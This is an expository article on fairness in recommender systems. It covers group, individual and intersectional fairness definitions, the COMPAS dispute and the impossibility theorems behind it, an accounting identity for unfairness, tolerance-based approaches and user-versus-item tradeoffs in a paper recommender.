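# Combining several definitions of fairness in recommender systems: conflicts, intersectional and multi-criteria methods, and unsolved questions of theory

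## What fairness can mean in a recommender system

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as films, songs, jobs, loans or research papers, for each user. Users pay most attention to the top of a list, so the order affects both what they find and whose items get seen. A musician whose songs never reach the top of anyone's list gains little from being in the catalogue. Research on fairness in recommender systems studies who benefits from recommendations, who doesn't, and when the difference is unjust.

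The field has no agreed definition of fairness, so it is safer to speak of fairness definitions in the plural. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, traces much of the variety to the system's different stakeholders, who may disagree about what is fair. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues reviewed more than 160 publications for *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) and found that most did not make clear which moral claim they were addressing. A fairness definition is a condition that a system must meet to count as fair in one stated sense. A fairness metric is a number that measures how far the system is from meeting that condition.

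### From past behaviour to a ranked list

A recommender starts from records of past behaviour, which can be arranged in a large table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Each filled cell records a rating, a click or a purchase. Almost all the cells are empty, because each user has interacted with only a small fraction of the items. The system's main task is to estimate the missing values. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes one long-standing technique, which finds users with similar rows and averages their ratings. Another learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item, chosen so that combining a user's list with an item's list reproduces the known cells as closely as possible. Both techniques produce a predicted relevance score for each pair of user and item. The system then ranks the items by score and shows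 the user the top of the ranking.

Many systems then re-rank the finished list, reordering it to meet some other goal. Suppose a film service predicts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three films by men and 0.65 for a film by a woman. A re-ranker required to include a woman's film in the top three replaces the film scored 0.7 with the one scored 0.65, which slightly lowers the list's predicted relevance. Designers can also intervene earlier, by altering the data or the training, but re-ranking needs no retraining. Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis, in *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*, name this as the main advantage of re-ranking for systems already in use.

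Users then click on some of what they see, and the clicks become the next round of data. Popular items gather more clicks, so the system estimates their relevance more accurately, and they keep their places in the recommendations. This feedback loop matters because several fairness definitions treat the recorded data as a reliable guide to what people want or deserve.

### Four choices behind a definition

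Defining fairness in a recommender system requires deciding who should be treated fairly, what good the system distributes, which people or items to compare, and what rule should set their shares.

User fairness, or consumer fairness, concerns the people who receive recommendations. Item fairness concerns the items or their suppliers, and many authors call fairness to suppliers provider or producer fairness. The roles depend on the product. On a site that recommends vacancies, job seekers are the users and employers the suppliers, while in a tool that recommends candidates to recruiters, these roles are reversed. Both sides may have a claim to fairness at once. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of a site for rented flats, which should neither steer tenants by ethnicity or religion nor steer tenants with poor credit towards landlords from minorities. Shafiloo and colleagues note that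 a system may treat a supplier fairly overall but still show only a few popular items from its stock.

According to *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026), definitions of item fairness typically concern differences in exposure, and definitions of user fairness differences in effectiveness. Exposure is how much the system shows an item, and effectiveness is how well its recommendations fit the user.

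The two calculations often share a discount for position. A common discount gives place r in a list the weight 1/log₂(r + 1), so first place counts 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) calculates a supplier's exposure by adding up such logarithmic weights for every place that the supplier's items occupy in all users' lists. With the weights above, a record label with a song in first place for one user and in third place for another has an exposure of 1.5. Evaluators calculate effectiveness for one user by adding up the weights of the places that hold relevant items and dividing by the highest total that any order could have reached. The result, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), is a score from 0 to 1 for how near the top of a list the relevant items are. If a user's only two relevant items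 are first and third, the score is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92.

Exposure is limited because only one item can be first in a list, so a supplier who gains that place takes it from another. Effectiveness, or the quality of the recommendations users get, usually has no such limit. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that a system can improve for some users without hurting others, and they advise caution with methods that only reduce the gap between groups of users. Such methods can close the gap by making recommendations worse for the better-served group. Scarce goods are an exception. Shafiloo and colleagues observe that giving one user a concert ticket or medical appointment can deprive another.

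The comparison may be between groups or between individuals. Group fairness requires that two or more groups, such as women and men, fare equally well on average. Individual fairness requires that the system treat similar people, or similar items, similarly. Formally, if the distance between individuals i and j is at most δ, the distance between the decisions about them must be at most ε. What this condition requires in practice depends on how distance is measured. If the measure places two equally skilled applicants far apart because they went to different schools, the condition permits the system to treat them very differently. It also permits identical treatment of dissimilar people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) stress in *Fairness in Recommendation* that neither kind of fairness implies the other. Groups can have equal averages despite large differences within each group, and a system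 can treat members of the same group alike while serving one group much better than another.

The remaining choice is the rule that sets each group's share of exposure. Suppose that 20 of the 100 artists on a music service are women and that their songs account for 30 per cent of all predicted relevance. Women would get 50 per cent of the exposure if the two groups had equal shares, 20 per cent if shares followed group size, and 30 per cent if they followed merit, measured by predicted relevance. If women receive 25 per cent, they get more than the group-size rule would give them but less than either of the other two would. Other targets are possible, such as the mix of artists in each user's past listening.

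Merit is judged by predicted relevance, which comes from past behaviour. If earlier recommendations gave women's songs little exposure, a low score partly reflects that lack of exposure, so merit may be a more arbitrary rule than it looks. Ekstrand and colleagues describe the disagreement using two assumptions from Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the data measure people accurately, so differences in treatment may follow differences in the data. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike for the purpose at hand, so a difference between them in the data is itself a product of discrimination. The recorded data alone cannot show which assumption is right.

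### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Three criteria for group fairness recur throughout the literature. They come from research on classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. A stands for a person's group, Y for the true outcome, and R for the system's score or decision. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

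A hypothetical job site decides whether to show one vacancy to each of 200 users. Y indicates whether the job would suit the user, and R indicates whether the site shows it to them.

| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| Job suits, site shows it | 40 | 28 |
| Job suits, site does not show it | 10 | 7 |
| Job does not suit, site shows it | 10 | 13 |
| Job does not suit, site does not show it | 40 | 52 |
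| Total | 100 | 100 |

The job suits 50 per cent of the younger users and 35 per cent of the older ones. These shares are the two groups' base rates.

Independence, R ⊥ A, requires the same distribution of scores in every group, whatever the true outcomes: P(R = r | A = a) = P(R = r | A = b) for every score r and all groups a and b. The site shows the job to 50 per cent of younger users and 41 per cent of older ones, so independence fails. The criterion suits the view that the groups are equal. Its weakness is that it ignores which members of each group are selected. A site could satisfy it by choosing younger users carefully and picking older users at random until the percentages matched.

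Separation, R ⊥ A | Y, requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores across groups. The site shows the job to 80 per cent of the users it suits in each group (40 of 50, and 28 of 35) and to 20 per cent of those it does not suit (10 of 50, and 13 of 65). Separation therefore holds, and the error rates are equal. But the criterion is only as good as the record of outcomes. If the site judges suitability from past hiring, and employers used to turn older applicants away, equal error rates against that record are weak evidence of fairness.

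Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, requires that a given score correspond to the same probability of a good match in every group. The job suits 80 per cent of the younger users who are shown it (40 of 50) but only 68 per cent of the older users (28 of 41), so sufficiency fails. Ordinary training often produces approximate sufficiency when group membership can be determined from the data, so the criterion tends to require fairly little change.

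The site could satisfy sufficiency by showing the job to only 25 older users, including 20 whom it suits. The job would then suit 80 per cent of those who see it and 20 per cent of those who do not, in both groups. But the site would reach only 57 per cent of the older users whom the job suits, which would violate separation. Except in special cases, no two of the three criteria can hold together when base rates differ.

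Applying these classifier criteria to recommenders takes some care. According to Ekstrand and colleagues, the standard definitions assume that each decision is separate from the others, is made only once, and concerns an outcome that does not depend on who is looking. A recommender ranks items, so giving one item a good position takes that position from another. It also ranks repeatedly, so an item placed low in one list can be placed high in a later one, and a designer can seek fairness across many lists instead of within each one. Relevance is partly a matter of taste, so the same song may suit one user but not another. In a recommender, the letter A may also stand for either a group of users or a group of items.

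### Groups that overlap

Most group definitions examine one attribute at a time, such as sex, race or age. This can miss discrimination based on a combination of attributes, as the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which examined how American courts had handled discrimination claims by Black women. In DeGraffenreid v General Motors, five Black women challenged a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff based on seniority. The court would hear a claim about race or a claim about sex, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another suit against the same employer. Crenshaw concluded that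 under this approach the law protected Black women only as far as their experience matched that of white women or of Black men.

Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injury may come from one direction, from another, or from several at once. Her idea, called intersectionality, is that Black women sometimes suffer discrimination as Black women, which is more than race discrimination and sex discrimination added together. Averages can hide such a harm. Suppose a site shows a well-paid job to 60 of 100 Black men, 60 of 100 white women, 20 of 100 Black women and 20 of 100 white men. The rate is 40 per cent for both races and for both sexes, so checking either attribute alone finds perfect equality, even though a Black woman is only a third as likely as a Black man to see the job.

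One remedy is to measure each intersectional group (people who share two or more memberships) separately, but smaller groups provide weaker statistical evidence. Another of Crenshaw's cases, Moore v Hughes Helicopters, shows this difficulty. The court limited the plaintiff to statistics about Black women. There were so few that promoting two of them would have brought the number of Black women supervisors up to the expected average, and the court declined to find discrimination on those figures. Measuring groups this way also raises a conceptual concern. Ekstrand and colleagues, drawing on work by Hoffmann, warn that treating identities as coordinates in a table reduces intersectionality to what a formal operation can capture, which may not match people's lives. In recommenders, a group of users can also cross with a group of items, so that the unit of comparison is a set of user-item pairs,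 such as women paired with films of one genre.

### Several criteria at once

In work on fairness, a multi-criteria method optimises or aggregates several fairness criteria together. Li and colleagues use "hybrid fairness" to mean nearly the same thing, trying to satisfy more than one fairness requirement at once, and note that some requirements contradict each other. The older term "multi-criteria recommender" is unrelated. It refers to a system in which users rate an item on several qualities, such as a hotel's cleanliness, location and service, and the software combines these ratings to predict an overall preference. Those criteria describe one user's taste, so a system can handle all of them well and still treat its users or suppliers unfairly.

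Methods, theorems and measurements that combine fairness definitions differ in which definitions they combine, how they combine them, and what they leave out. Combining two definitions for the same users is a different problem from combining one for users with one for suppliers. Designers may take a weighted sum of the metrics, set a minimum for one while maximising another, or alternate between the criteria, and each arrangement resolves conflicts differently. A method that balances users against suppliers may still omit the overlapping groups on either side, and a metric that covers those groups may measure only exposure.

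## The COMPAS dispute and why three reasonable criteria cannot all hold

The theorems behind much of the fairness literature came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program used in American courts. Made by Northpointe, it estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. It uses answers to 137 questions on subjects such as employment, drugs and family, none about race, and gives a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

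Like COMPAS, a recommender that estimates whether a user will want an item gives scores that represent probabilities, and the people it scores fall into groups. The impossibility results therefore also apply to recommendation, at least for comparisons between groups on the same side of the system. Conflicts between users and items have other causes.

### Two readings of one table

The dispute began in May 2016, when reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants in *Machine Bias*. They had matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records, treating a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts.

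| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom a program wrongly flags. It was 45 per cent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the program rated low, was 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants. Both differences worked against Black defendants, and separation did not hold.

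Northpointe rejected the charge in equivant's *Response to ProPublica* (equivant sells the Northpointe software). The reply relied on predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, to be the same in every group. PPV was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, so a medium or high rating meant roughly the same thing for both. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that the proper test was calibration, here another name for sufficiency. They found that COMPAS passed it.

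Both sides calculated correctly, but they measured different things. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by the program, while Northpointe measured how many of the people it flagged went on to reoffend. A judge doesn't know who will reoffend, and so has reason to want a rating to mean the same for every defendant. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to want the same chance of being wrongly flagged as others who will not.

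The COMPAS data also have faults. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that left too many reoffenders in the file. Correcting it lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction changes PPV but barely moves the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those is calculated only among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the PPV figures of 63 and 59 per cent are probably too high. Reoffending is also measured by arrests, which are not the same as crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is a product of policing, and treating that part as a real difference in behaviour means making the "what you see is what you get" assumption.

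### How base rates force the error rates apart

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tied the two claims together in one equation. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, pN reoffend, and the program catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

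FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation holds for any yes-or-no prediction, since it only rearranges the entries of a two-by-two table. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, the program flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Since 60 per cent of its flags are correct, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, it flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 0.17. A designer who wants to equalise the false positive rates must let PPV or FNR differ between the groups.

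In the Broward County data, the base rates of reoffending are 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. The actual false positive rates are 45 per cent and 23 per cent respectively. If white defendants had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants but kept their own base rate, the equation would give them a false positive rate of 27 per cent, so the difference in base rates alone would produce most of the gap. Chouldechova found that a substantial gap remained when only scores above 7 counted as "higher risk", a stricter cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics thought too low. COMPAS came close to predictive parity at every cutoff from 4 upwards, so some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable at all of them.

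ProPublica later covered this research under the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Unequal error rates are inevitable only if the same rating must stand for the same level of risk in both groups. A court could equalise the error rates by dropping that requirement and using a different cutoff for each group.

The choice matters when ratings affect punishment. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which people with a high rating receive a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the extra time. If a medium or high rating added 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 2.6 months more than their white counterparts, even though the policy does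 not refer to race and the ratings satisfy predictive parity.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the members of each group who receive a score of v, a share v have the outcome.
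- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration in this sense is slightly stronger than sufficiency. Of the people who score 0.7, 70 per cent in each group must have the predicted outcome, whereas sufficiency requires only that the percentage be the same in each group. The balance conditions are weaker than separation because they compare only average scores.

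The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, everyone with the outcome gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, though it is useless for telling people apart. More informative scores may also meet them.

A short proof uses only averages. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

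(1 − p)x + py = p.

Each group has one such equation. It is x + y = 1 for a base rate of 0.5, and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 for a base rate of 0.3. The two lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the lines would coincide, and many values of x and y would satisfy both equations.

The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it covers human judges as well as software. Kleinberg and colleagues also apply it to advertising. Suppose a larger share of men than women on a site want to see football advertisements. Calibration requires that, among users with an estimated 30 per cent chance of interest, 30 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women are interested. Balance requires that interested women get the same average estimate as interested men. Without perfect prediction, the site cannot meet both requirements and also give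 uninterested men and women the same average estimate.

Other pairs of criteria conflict for similar reasons. Researchers on educational and employment tests had already found incompatible definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) review this history in *The Pokémon Theorem* before turning to arbitrary lists of criteria. They also give short proofs that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ, unless scores are perfect or carry no information. For example, sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their group. If independence also holds, both groups have the same distribution of scores, so they must have the same overall rate, which contradicts the assumption that base rates differ.

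### The conflict as a matter of degree

Almost no real system satisfies a criterion exactly, so designers need to know how large the violations must be. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) answers this with an equation that holds whether or not any criterion is met.

Let G be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, Y the true outcome (1 or 0) and Z the score. The equation assumes global calibration: among all people with score z, taking both groups together, a share z have the outcome. Within each group the share may still differ from z. Two gaps then describe unfairness, with E standing for an average:

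- Miscalibration at score z: δ_C(z) = E[Y | Z = z, G = 1] − E[Y | Z = z, G = 0].
- Error imbalance at outcome y: δ_B(y) = E[Z | Y = y, G = 1] − E[Z | Y = y, G = 0].

Each gap gets a weight. For a score z the weight is Var(G | Z = z) × P(Z = z), which is large where many people have that score and both groups are well represented among them. The weights for outcomes have the same form. Write δ_C for the weighted sum of miscalibration over all scores and δ_B for the weighted sum of imbalance over both outcomes. Then

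δ_C + δ_B = MSE × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)].

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (Y − Z)². The bracket measures how much more common one group is among people with the outcome than among people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. If every gap on the left is zero, either the MSE or the bracket must be zero, and these are the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues identified.

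The proof rests on the law of total covariance. To find how two quantities vary together, one can divide people into slices, average the covariance within the slices, and add the covariance between the slices' averages. Because G takes only two values, a difference between group averages multiplied by the variance of G is a covariance with G. The two weighted sums are therefore δ_C = E[Cov(Y, G | Z)] and δ_B = E[Cov(Z, G | Y)]. Slicing people by score gives

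Cov(Y, G) = δ_C + Cov(E[Y | Z], E[G | Z]) = δ_C + Cov(Z, G).

The second step uses global calibration to replace E[Y | Z] with Z. Slicing Cov(Z, G) by outcome gives

Cov(Z, G) = δ_B + Cov(E[Z | Y], E[G | Y]).

Since Cov(Y, G) also equals Cov(Y, E[G | Y]), combining the lines leaves

δ_C + δ_B = Cov(Y − E[Z | Y], E[G | Y]).

When Y is either 0 or 1, this covariance equals Var(Y) times the change in E[G | Y] times the change in Y − E[Z | Y], with both changes measured as Y goes from 0 to 1. The change in E[G | Y] is the bracket in the identity. Under global calibration, the change in Y − E[Z | Y] is MSE/Var(Y). Var(Y) then cancels, leaving the bracket times the MSE, which is the budget.

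If two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, 40 per cent of people overall have the outcome. The group with the higher base rate makes up 62.5 per cent of people with the outcome (0.25/0.40) and 41.7 per cent of people without it (0.25/0.60), a difference of 0.208. With a squared error of 0.20, the budget is 0.20 × 0.208, or 0.042, and halving the error to 0.10 halves the budget to 0.021.

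A budget of 0.042 is larger than it looks because the weights are small. If the score is perfectly calibrated within each group and the remaining imbalance is the same for both outcomes, people in the group with the higher base rate score about 0.17 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people in the other group with the same outcome. At the opposite extreme, a system could give everyone a score of 0.4. This removes all imbalance but raises the squared error to 0.24 and the budget to 0.05. The entire budget is then miscalibration, because the same score corresponds to a 50 per cent chance in one group and a 30 per cent chance in the other.

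Elzayn and Goldin also derive a version for yes-or-no predictions. With ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants, it gives COMPAS a budget of 0.026, of which 44 per cent is miscalibration and 56 per cent is error imbalance. Most of the miscalibration comes from the low rating. Among defendants rated low, 35 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Predictive parity does not capture this difference because it covers only the people flagged. The difference is compatible with Chouldechova's finding that COMPAS is roughly calibrated score by score, because merging scores 1 to 4 into one rating can create a gap if more of one group's members have a 4 and more of the other's have a 1.

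### Experiments on benchmark data

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard datasets covering income, German credit applicants and a Portuguese bank's marketing. They trained four kinds of model without the group variable, starting with one input feature and adding more, and then recalibrated the scores. As the extra features reduced the squared error, the sum of the two kinds of unfairness, miscalibration and imbalance, fell roughly in line with the identity. The split between them shifted, and some gaps changed direction. The identity is a theorem, so the experiment mainly shows that estimates from samples of ordinary size follow it closely.

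Their test of existing fairness methods is more informative, because the theorem does not determine how much accuracy a given method loses. They ran methods from two widely used software libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, along with their own model, which penalised imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to lower accuracy, which increased the budget. When the penalty applied only to people with the outcome, imbalance among people without it also shrank on some datasets, but on COMPAS it shifted so far that it reversed direction.

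An intervention that leaves squared error unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one term to another. Better prediction reduces total unfairness, although improving one particular fairness metric may well reduce accuracy.

### Limits of the identity

The budget is a net figure, so violations in opposite directions cancel. For example, a system might predict perfectly for one group and give every member of a second group a score of 0.5, where the groups are equal in size and both have a base rate of 0.5. The score is calibrated in both groups, and the budget is zero because the base rates are equal. Yet people with the outcome score 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, while people without it score 0 and 0.5. These two gaps of 0.5 cancel, so the sum does not show that the system serves the first group far better. Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that such offsets are acceptable.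 A regulator who cares about the largest gap, or about the total size of the gaps regardless of direction, has to measure that separately.

Global calibration is also a restriction. Designers often obtain it by adjusting the scores after training, and the calibration can fail when the population changes. Many recommenders use scores only to rank items, and stretching or compressing the whole scale doesn't change the ranking, so good rankings don't guarantee calibrated scores. The identity also covers only two groups at a time, and Elzayn and Goldin leave intersectional groups to future work.

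When outcomes are not binary, such as star ratings or hours of listening, all three criteria can hold at once. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example in which the outcome Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The system's only information is whether Y is above one half, and it predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. One group makes up 90 per cent of the people in the upper half and 10 per cent of those in the lower half, but within each half group membership is unrelated to Y. Although the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3 and the predictions are imperfect, people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction.

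This can happen because, with many possible outcomes, positive and negative contributions can cancel in the general form of the identity, which is the covariance reached before the last step of the proof. For the same reason, a more accurate model may have a larger budget. The impossibility returns under two further conditions: one group's share of the population moves in a single direction as the outcome rises, and average predictions change no faster than outcomes do. The example breaks the second condition because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint.

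### Allowing small differences

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) accept the theorems but question the demand for exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, they argue that practitioners are usually content if metrics differ by a few percentage points, and that within that tolerance many models satisfy criteria that conflict in theory.

They began with three metrics, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy. If each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by ε, the feasible share of all combinations of the two error rates is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε². For base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, this share is three quarters. The figure is encouraging, but accuracy is easy to combine with equal error rates. If a system's false positive and false negative rates are both 20 per cent in every group, its accuracy is 80 per cent in every group,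 whatever the base rates.

The combination in the COMPAS dispute replaces accuracy with PPV. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for this case, so they used a solver to count feasible combinations on a grid. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many solutions where base rates differed by less than 20 points. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50 per cent and PPV was high.

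They then used five real datasets, including Ukrainian school examinations, Taiwanese loans and American census surveys. For each of 32 pairings of a prediction task with a sensitive attribute, a solver searched for a selection of people that kept all three metrics within tolerance without lowering PPV. It found one for at least one list size in 29 pairings. One of the three failures was a German examination with base rates of 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones. In a task on travel time to work, the gap between racial groups was slightly larger but the base rates were closer to 50 per cent, and the solver succeeded for lists of 5 to 55 per cent of the sample.

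However, the solver had access to the true outcomes, which no deployed model has. The experiment therefore shows that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether anyone can find them using only the information available at the time of decision.

The accounting identity helps to explain the results of Bell and colleagues. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the weights on all the gaps add up to at most 0.49. If no gap may exceed five points, the weighted gaps total at most 0.024, so the squared error cannot be higher than about 0.12. With base rates of 0.45 and 0.35, the limit rises to about 0.24, which is roughly the error of giving everyone the same score. Staying within the limit is necessary but not sufficient for keeping the gaps this small, and the limit concerns average scores, whereas Bell and colleagues use error rates. But it shows why small gaps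 are much easier to achieve when base rates differ only modestly or the model is more accurate. It also fits an approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which nearly fair scores require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, although these requirements can be loose when the tolerance is five points.

Whether a gap in error rates is acceptable can depend on whether the tolerance applies to differences or to ratios. By Chouldechova's equation, if two groups have equal PPV, equal FNR and base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the first group's false positive rate is always 2.33 times the second's. If the program flags so few people that FNR is 0.9, with PPV still at 0.6, the rates are 6.7 and 2.9 per cent. The difference is under four points and would pass a tolerance on differences, though an innocent member of the first group is still more than twice as likely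 to be flagged. ProPublica's complaint that Black defendants faced nearly double the risk was about a ratio. Bell and colleagues find that short selection lists often make joint fairness easier, which may be partly because small rates cannot differ by many points.

Someone must therefore choose the tolerance, and Bell and colleagues recommend doing so beforehand, with the people affected. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, likewise recommend keeping conflicting metrics and setting acceptable limits for each, because dropping a metric also drops the moral view behind it. Pushing for exact equality can also widen a gap that was already small. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one common correction to models in eight evaluations. The gap in selection rates started below five points in four of them, and the correction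 widened it in three of those four, though four cases are too few to establish a rule.

Adding intersectional groups makes any tolerance harder to meet. A group's base rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so dividing women and men further by race cannot reduce the largest difference in base rates and usually increases it. Bell and colleagues conclude that fewer models will satisfy all the criteria as the groups become finer, although some models still did in their census data when they combined race with sex.

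## Fairness to readers against fairness to papers: a recommender for arXiv

Fairness to users and fairness to items conflict because exposure is scarce, regardless of base rates. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, built a prototype recommender for arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They found that if every reader gets only their best match, more than 47 per cent of papers have less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of reaching anyone, even when there are as many readers as papers. To give those papers an audience, the recommender must show some readers papers they like less. How much worse the recommendations get, and for which readers, depends mainly on how far readers' tastes differ.

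### A floor for the worst-off paper

In Greenwood and colleagues' model, the system shows each user one item, and the designer sets the probability ρ_ij that user i sees item j. Each match gives the user and the item the same value w_ij, which might be the chance of a click. Readers want relevant papers and authors want interested readers, so their interests partly agree. They still conflict because a weak paper benefits most from being shown to the reader most likely to open it, and that reader would rather see a stronger paper.

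To compare users and items fairly, the model divides each one's expected utility by the most that the system could give it if nobody else mattered:

U_i = Σ_j ρ_ij w_ij / max_j w_ij

I_j = Σ_i ρ_ij w_ij / Σ_i w_ij

A user scores 1 if the system always shows them their favourite item, and an item scores 1 only if every user sees it. If item scores weren't scaled this way, an item that everybody finds dull would need far more exposure than other items to match their scores.

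User fairness is the lowest U_i of any user, and item fairness is the lowest I_j of any item. Both concern individuals, so the designer needs no data on group membership. If I* is the highest level that item fairness can reach, the designer's problem is to

maximise min_i U_i subject to min_j I_j ≥ γI*.

This constrained optimisation maximises user fairness while keeping fairness to papers above a floor. The parameter γ sets the floor, from 0 (no floor) to 1 (the strictest floor possible). The price of fairness is the relative loss in user fairness when γ goes from 0 to 1. With no floor, all users see their favourite paper and user fairness is 1, so the price is 1 minus the user fairness under the strictest floor.

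Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) use the term instead for a loss to the platform. In *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations*, the platform maximises revenue subject to one floor for items and another for users, and the price of fairness is the share of revenue it loses. They proved an upper limit on this loss. The limit rises with the largest amount by which the most profitable recommendations would leave any item or user below its floor. They tested the framework on Amazon clothing reviews, with 30 products, five types of user and up to three products per visit. Raising the floor for items reduced revenue steadily. Raising the floor for users barely reduced revenue until that floor came close to its maximum, because the products that users liked were mostly the ones that earned money.

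### Opposed tastes and shared tastes

Greenwood and colleagues explain the effect of diversity with two items. Every user values each item at either 1 − ε or ε, where ε is small. If the items are papers and ε = 0.1, every reader values each paper at either 0.9 or 0.1.

Suppose first that half the readers prefer paper A and half prefer paper B. The system can show everyone their favourite, so every reader scores 1. Each paper gets 0.9 from each reader who prefers it and misses the 0.1 it could have had from each of the others, so it gets 90% of the utility it could have had and scores 0.9. This policy already produces the greatest possible total utility, so no other policy can raise the lower of the two papers' scores, and the price of fairness is zero.

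Now suppose that all readers prefer A. If the system shows B with probability q, then B scores q and A scores 1 − q, so the strictest floor requires q = 1/2. Each reader scores [0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q]/0.9, which falls from 1 to 0.56 as q rises from 0 to 1/2, so the price of fairness is 44 per cent. Raising q above 1/2 helps neither the readers nor the worse-off paper. When q is below 1/2, a reader's score is at most (1 − q) + ε and the worse-off paper's score is q, so the two add up to at most 1 + ε. Raising B's score therefore lowers the readers' scores by almost as much. When tastes were opposed, the same two scores added up to 1.9.

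The theorem on preference diversity extends this to any number of items and two types of user whose rankings are exact opposites. If a share α of users belongs to the first type, the price of fairness falls as α rises from 0 to one half, then rises as α increases to 1. In the two-paper example, the price is 29 per cent if a tenth of readers prefer A and 19 per cent if a fifth do. The majority bears this loss because too few readers prefer A for it to reach the floor, so the system must also show it to some readers who prefer B.

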